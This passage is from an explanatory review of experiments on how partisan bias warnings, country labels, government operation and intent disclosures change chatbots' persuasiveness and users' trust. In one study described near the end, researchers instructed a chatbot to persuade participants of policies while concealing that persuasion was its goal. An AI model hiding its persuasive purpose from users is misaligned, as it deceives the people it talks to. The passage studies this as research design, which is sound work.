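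*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports a similar result from two experiments with 1,223 people. A general warning lowered their trust in AI-generated information, but did not significantly reduce the influence of a misleading AI-written article on their reasoning. People may already know that chatbots make mistakes, so a reminder may add little. A claim that ChatGPT favours the other party is more likely to be new to them, since most of DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group had no strong opinion about its political bias.

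Altman's politics seem to have made little difference. The effects of the heavy and light warnings differed by only 0.07 points, less than the standard error of either estimate. The heavy warning also used firmer language in places, so even this small difference may not be due to the donations, the quotation or the photograph. Every group that read about Altman also read about skewed training data, so the experiment cannot show the effect of news about a donation alone, which is the kind of news QuitGPT's supporters were sharing.

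### Differences between respondents

Republicans had heard more about "woke AI" before the experiment than Democrats had, and in the control group they were more likely to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The partisan warnings raised this suspicion in both parties, to similar levels. The heavy warning's effect on persuasion was somewhat larger among Democrats, as one would expect if more of the information was new to them, but the difference between the parties could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40).

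DiGiuseppe and Robison also found no reliable differences in the effect between strong and weak partisans, or between people with more and less hostility toward the other party. The effect also did not vary detectably with respondents' initial trust in AI or how much they said they knew about the topic. The heavy warning seemed to reduce persuasion on four of the six topics, and the estimates for the other two were near zero, but the differences between topics were not significant either. They had planned for about 500 people in each group, enough to detect the main effect. Finding a difference between subgroups takes a much larger sample, so strong partisans may well react more than this experiment could show.

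Some respondents probably paid little attention to the warnings. When asked at the end of the survey which bias it had mentioned, if any, between 76% and 80% answered correctly. The effect on people who took in the warning may therefore be larger than the average effect.

### Arguing back

To find out whether suspicious users ignored ChatGPT's arguments or disputed them, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words each respondent wrote and had a second language model, GPT-5 mini, compare the transcripts in pairs. For each pair, the model judged which person was more argumentative, meaning they disputed claims, demanded justification or offered counter-arguments. In a separate run, it judged which person was more dismissive. The researchers matched each transcript with 15 others at random, and because each also came up as a match for other transcripts, it appeared in about 30 comparisons.

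They converted these judgments into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a method that can also rank chess players from the results of their games. If two respondents have scores *a* and *b*, then

probability that the first is judged more argumentative = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives 73%. The researchers could then compare average scores between groups.

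After the heavy warning, respondents wrote more and argued more, and they showed little sign of becoming dismissive or putting in less effort. This is evidence against the idea that people use a chatbot's politics as an excuse to stop listening, at least when they can't leave the conversation. However, a respondent who repeated the warning and accused ChatGPT of bias would also have counted as argumentative, so part of the increase in arguing may not reflect closer engagement with the economics.

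DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret the arguing as motivated reasoning to defend party loyalties, but it can also be sensible to question a source more closely after hearing that it is biased.

The rent-control example helps separate these explanations. If a Republican who supports rent control reads that ChatGPT leans left, and ChatGPT then argues against rent control, the argument deserves more weight, because it supports a usually conservative position despite the chatbot's supposed bias. Yet the warnings reduced persuasion whether or not a misconception matched the position of the respondent's party. This suggests that people resisted the chatbot as a whole rather than correcting for a particular lean. The results also fit poorly with motivated reasoning, which would normally predict the strongest resistance from committed partisans defending their own party's positions. The experiment did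 not detect that pattern.

It is also unclear whether arguing protected people's beliefs. Because the warning was randomly assigned, we know it caused both the extra arguing and the smaller change in belief, but not whether the arguing caused the smaller change. People who remain unconvinced after the first round may simply have more to object to in the second. An experiment could test this by giving warned users a written argument and no chance to reply. If they discounted it as much as warned users who could reply, typing out objections would not explain their resistance.

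### Trust and willingness to continue

The heavy warning also changed what people thought of the conversation and of AI. The table gives each effect in standard deviations so that effects on answers to different questions can be compared.

| Outcome | Effect of the heavy warning |
|---|---|
| How persuasive respondents found ChatGPT's arguments | −0.31 |
| Support for policymakers using AI on subjects outside their expertise | −0.24 |
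| Belief change in the conversation | −0.22 |
| Willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their own opinions | −0.20 |
| Trust in chatbots to give reliable information | −0.10 |

The warning reduced persuasion more than twice as much as it reduced general trust, so political suspicion affected more than what people say about trust. The warning was about political topics, whereas the trust question was about chatbots like ChatGPT and any topic the respondent cared about. A user can doubt what ChatGPT says about tax cuts without expecting it to be wrong about a medical term.

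The lower willingness to continue may also not extend to other uses of ChatGPT. Few people open it to have their political opinions challenged, and someone who does not want to repeat that exercise may keep using it for everything else. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not track what respondents did afterward.

Some earlier evidence suggests that disagreeing with a chatbot about politics can affect people's opinions of AI generally. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) describes 58 people who became less supportive of Trump after talking to language models and tended to become more favourable toward AI. Another 32 Trump supporters kept or increased their support for him, and they thought less of AI afterwards. But people were not randomly assigned to these groups. Some of the 32 may have disliked AI because it argued with them, while others may have resisted its arguments because they disliked the conversation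 for some other reason.

### Why most of the persuasion survived

Even after the heavy warning, ChatGPT retained 72% of its persuasive effect. Research on conspiracy theories suggests this is because much of the effect comes from the evidence a chatbot supplies. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with 955 people in which such conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought they were talking to a human.

 

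*Just the Facts* (2026) reports that such conversations worked about as well when participants knew the chatbot's persuasive goal, when its answers were half as long, and when a single tailored message replaced the dialogue. The chatbot was much less effective only when it was told to persuade without facts and arguments. If the effect comes mostly from the content, doubts about the source can remove only part of it.

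Political cues don't always reduce persuasion. In *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), Americans read arguments on 24 policy issues, and some learned that their party's leader, Trump or Biden, took the opposite side. This didn't make them less receptive to the arguments. The cue gave people a partisan reason to disagree but didn't cast doubt on the arguments' source, which may be why it had less effect than a warning about ChatGPT.

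A warning can also make a chatbot less persuasive only if the chatbot was persuasive without it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. Participants' feelings about the parties changed, but their views on the issue did not, regardless of the chatbot's party. People may hold views on issues they care about more firmly than beliefs about trade deficits. If so, a chatbot's political reputation would make little difference to those views.

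DiGiuseppe and Robison tested one model in one session and did not survey participants later to see whether the effect lasted. They also gave the chatbot a persuasive task. When someone asks ChatGPT an ordinary question, it usually explains rather than tries to change their mind, so they may find less to resist. Participants received the warnings from researchers moments before the conversation. Outside the study, claims of bias often come from politicians whom many users distrust, and users may have forgotten those claims by the time they ask a question.

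### Existing beliefs about neutrality

*Artificial Influence?* (2025), by Natasha Goel and colleagues, had already looked for a link between perceived neutrality and persuasion and found none. Its 1,690 American participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief. Those in the treatment groups discussed it with GPT-4o for up to five rounds, but some thought they were talking to ChatGPT, some to an expert and some to another survey respondent. Overall, 29% switched to the accurate belief. The chatbot was significantly more persuasive as an "expert" than as a fellow respondent, but no more persuasive as ChatGPT than as a fellow respondent.

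Goel and colleagues found that among people who knew they were talking to ChatGPT, those who considered AI objective or knowledgeable were not detectably more persuaded than those who didn't. This seems to conflict with the 28% loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found, but they point out that Goel and colleagues measured beliefs about neutrality rather than manipulating them. People who consider AI neutral differ from sceptics in other ways. For example, they may use chatbots more and have already heard the arguments, which could hide a real effect of perceived neutrality.

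The two experiments also concern different beliefs. Doubting that AI is objective is closer to believing the undirected warning, which had no detectable effect, than to believing that ChatGPT favours the other party. A general doubt also may not come to mind during a conversation, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents had just read the warning.

Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, wrote that chatbots could become less persuasive if public trust in AI declined, either generally or within particular groups. The later experiment with partisan warnings supports the prediction about particular groups.

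### Advice on nonpolitical tasks

People also ask chatbots for help with non-political tasks, such as code, recipes and spreadsheets. Experiments with human advisers show that an adviser's political lean can matter even for non-political tasks. In *Epistemic spillovers*, Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to sort coloured shapes into "blaps" and "not blaps". No rule separated the two, so participants could not learn to sort the shapes themselves and had good reason to seek help.

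In the first stage, participants answered questions about shapes and politics and saw answers attributed to four other people. These advisers were actually computer programs, represented by pictures of animals. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political questions and two on 20%. Within each pair, one adviser was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than guessing. Participants saw whether each answer about a shape was right. In the second stage, they judged 120 new shapes, choosing one of two advisers to consult each time, and expected a bonus that depended on their performance.

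| Adviser | Rated competence at shapes (0–100) | Share of choices | Participant switched when the adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, accurate | 75 | 33% | 62% |
| Similar politics, guessing | 69 | 30% | 57% |
| Different politics, accurate | 63 | 24% | 58% |
| Different politics, guessing | 56 | 13% | 42% |

Participants thought the like-minded guesser was better at shapes than the accurate adviser who disagreed with them about politics, and they consulted the guesser more often. A statistical analysis suggested that political agreement made advisers more influential by making them seem more competent. Marks and colleagues found the same mistake about competence in a second experiment with 101 people. Participants again consulted the like-minded guesser more often than the accurate opponent (27% against 23%), but this difference could have been due to chance.

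These results may overstate the problem. Only participants who could reliably identify which advisers shared their politics reached the second stage (97 of 154 in the first experiment). Participants also knew nothing about the advisers except their politics and their answers about shapes, so politics was unusually prominent.

Zhang and Rand (2023), in *Sincere or motivated?*, found a similar bias when people judged whether nonpolitical news headlines were accurate. Democrats gave less weight to accurate information from Republicans than to the same information from Democrats, even though they could earn money for correct answers. They wrongly believed that Democrats were better at the task, a mistake much less pronounced among Republicans. Offering more money for an accurate assessment of the two parties' abilities did not change this belief, which suggests that it was sincere. But participants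 revised their opinions substantially after receiving feedback suggesting that the other party was competent.

Participants in Marks and colleagues' study also had feedback, but still misjudged their advisers. They had to keep their own tally of each adviser's correct answers, over only 20 shapes. Out of 20, an accurate adviser gets about 16 right and a guesser about 10, a difference that is easy to miss while also answering political questions.

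The most similar study with AI is *Artificial Intelligence Circumvents Identity-Driven Biases in Source Selection*, which also used a shape task. In that task, 277 participants slightly preferred consulting an AI over a human from the other political camp (by 0.19 standard deviations) and had no preference between the AI and a human from their own. In a political fact-checking task, 284 people preferred the AI to humans from either camp, even though they recognised that all the sources were equally competent. The paper attributes this to AI's perceived neutrality, which a warning of partisan bias contradicts. But the AI in these tasks had no partisan reputation, so the results don't show whether people would avoid one that did.

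Other experiments gave chatbots a political reputation but did not use a comparable nonpolitical task. *When AI is (not) in your camp* covers five studies with 3,293 Americans and Germans. Both conservatives and liberals placed more trust in chatbots that shared their politics, and making a chatbot seem more like the user increased trust and the intention to use it. In an exploratory analysis, a chatbot's recommendations appeared to influence real donations among people who did not know the charity. This does not show that they would have ignored the same advice from a chatbot on the other side.

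*Artificial Ideologies*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, describes a mistake much like the one about shapes. Its 483 participants considered an AI assistant that shared their views on politics, race or gender more objective than a neutral one, which explained why they were more willing to let it make decisions. However, they were judging its objectivity rather than its skill at unrelated work.

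An experiment could fill this gap by showing people the warning about ChatGPT's training data and then having them use ChatGPT for tasks involving shapes, arithmetic or code. The small fall in general trust after DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning suggests that a warning might make people rely on ChatGPT somewhat less for these tasks too. Similarly, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises experiments in which poor forecasts from one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. But users can often check nonpolitical answers quickly, as when a Republican who thinks ChatGPT is "woke" runs its code. If people respond to such feedback as Zhang and Rand's participants did, the warning's effect on these tasks should shrink with use.

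## Chatbots labelled by country or run by a government

The warnings in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment accused ChatGPT of favouring one side. Most people know something vaguer about the chatbots they use, such as that ChatGPT comes from an American company and DeepSeek from a Chinese one. They may infer from this that a government shapes the answers. When a government runs the chatbot, as the United States has done since September 2026, people don't have to infer its involvement, but they can still disagree about whether it makes the answers worse.

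### The same chatbot with an American or a Chinese name

Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested a country label on its own. In April 2026 they recruited a sample of Americans that matched the population in age, sex and ethnicity, and analysed the answers of 403 people. Each person rated one of two statements from 0 to 100: "Some Government Surveillance is Necessary for National Security" or "Social Media Makes People Stupid". The scale had no midpoint, so everyone had to take a side.

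Participants then read about a newly released chatbot, either "DiscoveryAI" from a new American company or "ZhengheAI" from a new Chinese company. The descriptions were otherwise the same, and both said the model was at the forefront of its country's AI research. In fact, everyone talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against each participant's position. The conversation lasted three rounds, and participants had to write at least ten words in each.

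Before the conversation, the Chinese label lowered "human-like trust", the belief that a chatbot is honest and well-meaning, by 0.26 standard deviations, but made practically no difference to trust in the chatbot's competence. Participants therefore judged trustworthiness separately from expertise, a distinction Hovland's school had also drawn.

The lower trust did not make the chatbot detectably less persuasive. Participants moved an average of 10.4 points toward its position, and the difference in movement between the two labels was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). As in DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, some of that movement may be ordinary fluctuation in survey answers.

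Liu and colleagues also had a language model rate the position expressed in each of the participants' 1,209 messages, without showing it which label the writer had seen. Participants' positions moved toward the chatbot's at about the same rate under both labels, and they conceded points about equally often. Only ten messages disparaged the chatbot or its origin, six aimed at the "Chinese" chatbot and four at the "American" one.

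Results on two measures of resistance were inconclusive. Participants made somewhat fewer counter-arguments against the "Chinese" chatbot, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's respondents argued more after a party warning. Participants also seemed slightly angrier with the "Chinese" chatbot. Neither difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but the study could not show that the labels had equal effects on these measures either.

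### How small an effect the study can rule out

To check whether the label's effect was really small or merely undetected, Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test with a bound of 0.28 standard deviations in either direction. If *d* is the observed difference and *SE* its standard error, the test calculates

t₁ = (0.28 + d) / SE

t₂ = (0.28 − d) / SE

and treats the labels as equivalent if both numbers exceed about 1.65. The published results imply that *d* and *SE* were both about 0.10, which gives 3.8 and 1.8. The labels therefore passed, though not by much.

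The bound of 0.28 was the smallest effect the study had enough participants to detect reliably, not the smallest effect that would matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, which is inside the bound. With a bound of 0.22, t₂ would fall to 1.2 and the test would fail. If the Chinese label had reduced persuasion by 0.22 standard deviations, a study of this size would have missed it about four times in ten. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the attitude ratings do not show that a country label matters less than a party warning.

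Participants moved by an average of 0.59 standard deviations, so a difference at the 0.28 bound would be nearly half of the chatbot's apparent effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a 28% loss of persuasion, which would be only about 0.17 standard deviations here. This study would have missed a loss of that size more often than not.

Liu and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It favoured "no difference" by 12 to 1. But their method compares "no difference" with a wide range of possible effects, many much larger than 0.22, so it can favour "no difference" even when a small effect is plausible. The evidence for "no difference" was also weaker for surveillance, the political topic (3.5 to 1), than for social media (14 to 1). They had expected the label to matter most for surveillance.

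The transcripts provide better evidence that the label had little effect. The equivalence test also passed for how much people's stated positions changed between their first and last messages, with a bound of 0.20, slightly below the effect of the party warning. However, this measure was only modestly related to changes in people's own ratings, and someone can concede a point in conversation without changing their mind.

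### Why a country label might matter less

If a country label does have a smaller effect than a party warning, the most likely reason is that "Developed by a Chinese company" includes no claim that the answers are slanted, or in whose favour. DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias also left out whom the bias favoured, and it had no detectable effect. Participants in the country experiment may not have suspected political influence at all. After the conversation, they rated the two chatbots' objectivity similarly, although the equivalence test for these ratings narrowly failed.

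The topics also gave people little reason for suspicion, since China has no obvious stake in whether Americans think social media makes people stupid. Some participants might have expected a Chinese company to defend government surveillance, but the chatbot did so only with people who opposed it, roughly a quarter of participants. An argument about Taiwan or tariffs on Chinese goods would be a harder test, because users could see how China might benefit if the chatbot persuaded them.

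The brands were invented, so nobody had read a news story about ZhengheAI. DiGiuseppe and Robison, by contrast, could show respondents real donations by the head of a company they already knew. The flattering introduction may have made ZhengheAI seem even more harmless. A familiar name such as DeepSeek might remind people of reports about Chinese censorship.

Liu and colleagues suggest that Americans feel more hostility toward the opposing party than toward a distant rival country. This is plausible, but they did not measure hostility toward China. They measured "collective narcissism", the belief that one's nation is exceptional and that others fail to recognise it. People who scored higher changed their minds less, but they resisted the "American" chatbot as much as the "Chinese" one. Collective narcissism therefore does not seem to have made them reject the foreign chatbot in particular.

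Forgetting the label cannot explain the result, because the analysis left out 40 people who failed to recall the chatbot's name or country. But these exclusions left 222 people with the Chinese label and 181 with the American one. If people who read about the American company were more likely to forget it, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label.

Between 2018 and 2020, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter began labelling outlets such as Russia's RT as funded or controlled by a government. Such a label is much closer to an accusation than a label giving a company's nationality. *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign misinformation* (Nassetta and Gross, 2020) tested these labels on election misinformation from RT. They could reduce the misinformation's effect on viewers, but only when they were too prominent to miss. The same label might work less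 well on a chatbot because a chatbot, unlike a video, can respond to a user's doubts.

### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

A connection to a government can also make a chatbot seem more trustworthy if users trust that government. In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China between February and April 2025, all of whom had used at least one Chinese and one foreign AI product in the previous three months. Participants rated DeepSeek and ChatGPT on competence and reliability, and on emotional trust, which included whether they would share their feelings and ideas with the chatbot. They also rated their trust in the government and the Communist Party, including the government's handling of AI.

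The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 5. "Low" and "high" mean one standard deviation below and above the average level of trust in the government.

| Kind of trust | Trust in the government | DeepSeek | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence and reliability | Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Competence and reliability | High | 3.81 | 3.62 |
| Emotional | Low | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| Emotional | High | 3.68 | 3.25 |

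People who trusted the government less rated ChatGPT and DeepSeek about equally, while those who trusted it more preferred DeepSeek, especially on emotional trust. People with high trust in the government also rated ChatGPT higher than people with low trust did, so they seem to have trusted chatbots more in general, and the Chinese one most, rather than rejecting the foreign one. Huang and colleagues had also suggested that people who distrust the government might favour ChatGPT for its independence, but this group rated it only 0.02 points above DeepSeek on competence and below DeepSeek on emotional trust.

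These results are correlations, so something other than trust in the government may have made people prefer DeepSeek. Familiarity could explain the preference, because ChatGPT is hard to reach from mainland China without a tool for getting around the country's internet restrictions, and government supporters may be less inclined to use one. Respondents reported how often they used each chatbot, but the analyses controlled only for characteristics such as age, gender and education. Some respondents may also have thought it safer to praise both the Party and a Chinese product. A general habit of giving high ratings can't explain the gap between the chatbots, because the same people rated both.

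The survey did not ask whether people thought the government influenced DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek is a private company subject to Chinese content rules. Users might like its chatbot because it writes good Chinese, because they are proud of its success, or because state regulation reassures them. Only the last reason would mean that perceived political influence had raised trust. The ratings also measure attitudes, so they don't show whether anyone followed DeepSeek's advice more readily than ChatGPT's.

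### The US government's own chatbot

On 29 September 2026 the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, forms, fees and deadlines. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google is America.gov's technology partner. In its first days the chatbot contradicted Trump on controversial subjects, including his false claim to have won the 2020 election. It then stopped answering some political questions and avoided commenting on past elections, though it still corrected other claims by Trump. The change led to speculation that the administration had interfered, according to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026).

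Someone who noticed the change learned more about possible influence than they could have from a country label. But the reason for the change is unclear. Officials might have ordered it to protect the president, or managers might have ordered it because they thought a service for benefit claims should stay out of politics.

Trust in a government-run chatbot may well depend on the subject. On 5 October the polling company YouGov asked Americans how much they would trust a chatbot run by the federal government "to answer your questions about government services" (*How much, if at all, would you trust an AI chatbot* (2026)). The question does not cover elections or the president, so a person could trust America.gov on the deadline for a benefit claim, tell YouGov so, and still not believe what the chatbot says about the 2020 vote.

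A poll on federal information in general suggests how the parties might divide. Three weeks before the launch, AP-NORC (2026) reported that the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care had fallen from 26% in 2024 to 16%. For inflation and the cost of living, it fell from 26% to 18%. Trust fell particularly sharply among Democrats. USAFacts' *America's public data has a trust problem. Now what?* (2026), based on the same poll, notes that trust in federal agencies as a source of information about the government fell from 18% to 11%, the largest drop among 15 sources.

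A Republican replaced a Democrat as president between the two polls, and the Pew Research Center found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had shifted along party lines in the same way. Trust in a federal chatbot might therefore rise in one party and fall in the other after an election, even if the chatbot's answers stayed the same. But party loyalty doesn't explain everything, because Fortune (2026) reports that independents lost trust in government information under Biden and have not regained it under Trump. About six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents alike had little or no trust in what the federal government told them about vaccines.

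### Effects on trust in the government

A government's use of AI can also change what people think of the government. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had 1,198 people in Britain read about handling tax, approving welfare benefits and assessing risk in bail decisions. For each task, participants read either how human officials do the work now or how AI could do it, with an emphasis on the benefits. Some of the AI versions added a paragraph on one risk: that the state would come to depend on AI, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

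When people read only about the benefits, their trust in the government rose from 3.21 to 3.71, but their sense of losing control over its decisions also rose, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The extra trust may have come from the promise of a better service rather than from AI, because the descriptions of human officials mentioned no improvements. When the descriptions of AI also mentioned a risk, trust fell below its level for human officials. The sense of losing control rose from 4.14 with human officials to about 5.4, and around two thirds of people wanted the state to use less AI.

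The AI systems in these descriptions helped process people's taxes, benefits and bail, which is more consequential than answering a question. America.gov only provided information when it launched, so the results may not apply to it yet. But the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027. A mistake could then make someone lose a benefit, and being able to challenge it would matter much more.

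### Following a health department's chatbot

*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain, 2026) reports an experiment in rural India on whether people would act on answers from an official-sounding chatbot, and whether they could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In August 2024, the researchers interviewed 61 community health workers in the state of Rajasthan. These women, known as ASHAs, support mothers and newborns in their own villages, usually with limited training and supervision.

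The researchers designed four versions of a health chatbot and showed the workers pictures of its WhatsApp conversations. One version gave plain information. Another reported what most ASHAs in the area did, and a third told stories about individual colleagues. The fourth displayed the health department's emblem and cited its guidelines.

Each worker compared the versions in pairs and chose the one she preferred in each pair. She then read four answers and said whether she would follow each one. About half of the answers were wrong. One question was about a mother who wanted to give birth in a clinic or hospital against her family's wishes. The right answer was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong one was to stop. The counts below combine routine questions with harder ones like this and are calculated from the percentages Wadhwa and colleagues report.

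| Version | Preferred | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain information | 22 of 61 | 21 of 25 | 18 of 33 |
| What most ASHAs do | 36 of 61 | 23 of 29 | 20 of 29 |
| Colleagues' stories | 53 of 61 | 24 of 28 | 34 of 36 |
| Health department | 11 of 61 | 35 of 39 | 2 of 25 |

The health department's version was the least popular, but workers were far better at telling right answers from wrong ones with it than with the other versions. Simple distrust would have made them reject more of the right answers too, so it can't explain this. In interviews, workers said the official tone was a reason to slow down and compare the advice with what they knew. The friendly version had the opposite effect. One worker said that when it confirmed something she did every day, she agreed without thinking.

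The wording of the answers may also have contributed. When the official version was wrong, it misstated guidelines that the workers had learned in training, so they could check its claims. The friendly version's wrong answer about the birth said that a colleague had stopped counselling when the family resisted, a plausible claim that the workers had no way to check. The mix of questions also varied somewhat between versions, and with only 25 wrong answers from the health department, a few easy ones could have made a noticeable difference.

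Most people who use a government chatbot know less about the subject than these workers did. An American who asks America.gov about an unfamiliar benefit has no training to check the answer against, so an official tone might make a wrong answer more convincing. The workers also only reported what they would do, and they judged pictures of a chatbot, so they could not ask it follow-up questions.

The workers' preferences matter in everyday use, where nobody would give them the official version and ask them to judge it. One worker said the official version felt as if it "was checking me instead of helping me". Many already asked other ASHAs before going to a supervisor, partly to avoid being judged. They might avoid an official chatbot in the same way and miss its correct answers, however carefully they would have checked them.

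## Telling users who is behind a chatbot and what it was told to do

Users who see only an official emblem or a country's name have to guess what a chatbot's operators want from them. A notice can remove the need to guess if it reveals enough. An identity label states only that the user is dealing with an AI, which EU law has required chatbot providers to make clear since 2 August 2026. An intent disclosure states what the operators instructed the chatbot to achieve and how.

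*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared an identity label with an intent disclosure in an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July. The identity label made practically no difference to how much a chatbot changed people's attitudes, while the intent disclosure roughly halved the change.

### One chatbot with three notices

Each participant rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot for two to six rounds, then rated it again. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for the policy regardless of the participant's view. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took the policies from an earlier experiment, favouring those on which a chatbot had been persuasive so that there would be an effect for a notice to weaken. They presented the conversation as outreach from "a campaign promoting this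 policy". They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that persuasion was its goal.

The control group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first had to spend at least ten seconds on a card stating that they would be talking to an AI chatbot, not a person, and a banner repeated this during the conversation. The third group's card added that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion". It also named the position the chatbot would defend, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that it had been told not to admit what it was doing. The chatbot had no information about which notice a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to it.

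The ratings from 1 to 7 in the table are model estimates for someone who was neutral about the policy at the start.

| Outcome | No notice | Identity label | Intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in support for the policy (0–100) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of being persuaded (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.49 | 5.20 |
| Agreement that the chatbot "tried to manipulate me" (1–7) | 2.57 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
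| Counter-arguing (1–7) | 3.45 | 3.60 | 4.09 |
| Acceptability of the campaign's methods (1–7) | 4.85 | 4.80 | 4.46 |
| Support for penalising the campaign (1–7) | 3.49 | 3.45 | 3.81 |

Once the analysis accounted for people's initial attitudes, the identity label changed persuasion by only 0.06 points. This result easily met the 3.7-point bound that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had set for their equivalence test, and would have met a bound of 2.1 points, a sixth of the chatbot's effect in the control group. This is much stronger evidence of no difference than Liu and colleagues had for their country label.

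The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.2). This is a larger proportional loss than the 28% after DiGiuseppe and Robison's heavy warning, but the two effects are almost the same in standard deviations (0.25 and 0.22). The proportions differ because beliefs moved further in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, probably partly because survey answers ordinarily fluctuate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not select people for their views, so random changes in their participants' answers should roughly cancel out.

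People who read the intent disclosure also argued back more. About 15% of them used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced" in the chat, twice the share in either other group, and they wrote slightly more messages than the control group. They felt colder toward the chatbot but not significantly angrier. This resembles the response to DiGiuseppe and Robison's party warning, although the card didn't mention a party.

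Participants also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and agreed more that such an organisation is untrustworthy, deserves less support and should answer for its conduct in public. But these shifts were modest. Even after reading that the chatbot would hide its purpose, the average participant still found the campaign's approach more acceptable than not, and did not agree that the chatbot had tried to manipulate them.

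The experiment measured beliefs and impressions of the chatbot, including warmth and deception, but did not include a standard trust question or a choice for people to make. The drop in persuasion does not mean that people became better informed. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 claims as accurate, so the disclosure halved the influence of mostly true information. A campaign can still mislead with true statements by leaving out the other side's best ones, and checking individual claims would not catch this.

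### Why the identity label made no difference

Almost everyone already knew what the identity label told them. When Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked participants who they had been talking to, 98% of the control group and 99% of the other two groups said it was an AI chatbot. Three in ten people in the control group remembered an AI label, though they had not seen one. The label was also noticeable, since 98% of the people who saw it recalled it afterwards.

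But an AI label can also fail to make a message less persuasive when it tells people something new. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing the message to an "expert AI model", some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and the rest saw no label. Without a label, only 31% thought an AI had written the message and 39% thought a human had. Among people who saw a label, 92% believed it.

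The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The AI label changed this increase by 0.1 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8. Participants rated the message about as accurate, and were about as willing to share it, with or without the label. The study therefore detected no effect of the label on belief change or on something close to trust. It did not observe whether anyone actually shared a message.

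So people do not seem to treat AI authorship as a reason to reject an argument, at least when the argument rests on evidence. The word "expert" may have offset some suspicion of the machine. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people had firm opinions, so people might react differently to reading that ChatGPT wrote an argument about abortion.

In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that the same chatbot was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and confidence in other poorly supported beliefs fell by 5. Neither drop differed significantly between the two groups. The comparison is slightly weakened because only 45% of the "expert" group clearly described their partner as human, while 21% suspected an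 AI, but leaving out the suspicious participants did not change the result. The experiment measured belief, so it can't show whether people trusted the "expert" more.

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises an older meta-analysis of 121 experiments, which also found that AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes and behaviour, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do.

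*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference in an experiment with 554 British and American residents who had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines. Those who knew they were debating an AI lost about 7 points of confidence in a COVID conspiracy theory, while those who thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker lost about 13. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, which fits the idea that perceived neutrality matters. The result may differ from those of earlier experiments because medical questions make people warier of machines, or because public opinion of chatbots has worsened since then.

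However, the exclusion of some participants may explain part of the gap. Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the "human" group who doubted that their partner was human, leaving about 180, but made no equivalent exclusion in the AI group. People who see through a deception may also be harder to persuade. If the 87 had not changed their minds at all, including them would have cut the "human" group's average loss from 13 points to about 9, much closer to the AI group's 7.

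Labels work better on pictures than on written arguments. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on social media posts with AI-generated images reduced people's belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations and made people slightly less willing to share the posts. An image often serves as evidence that something happened, and learning that a computer generated it removes that evidence, but an argument about rent control can be just as good or bad whoever wrote it.

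### Which part of the intent disclosure mattered

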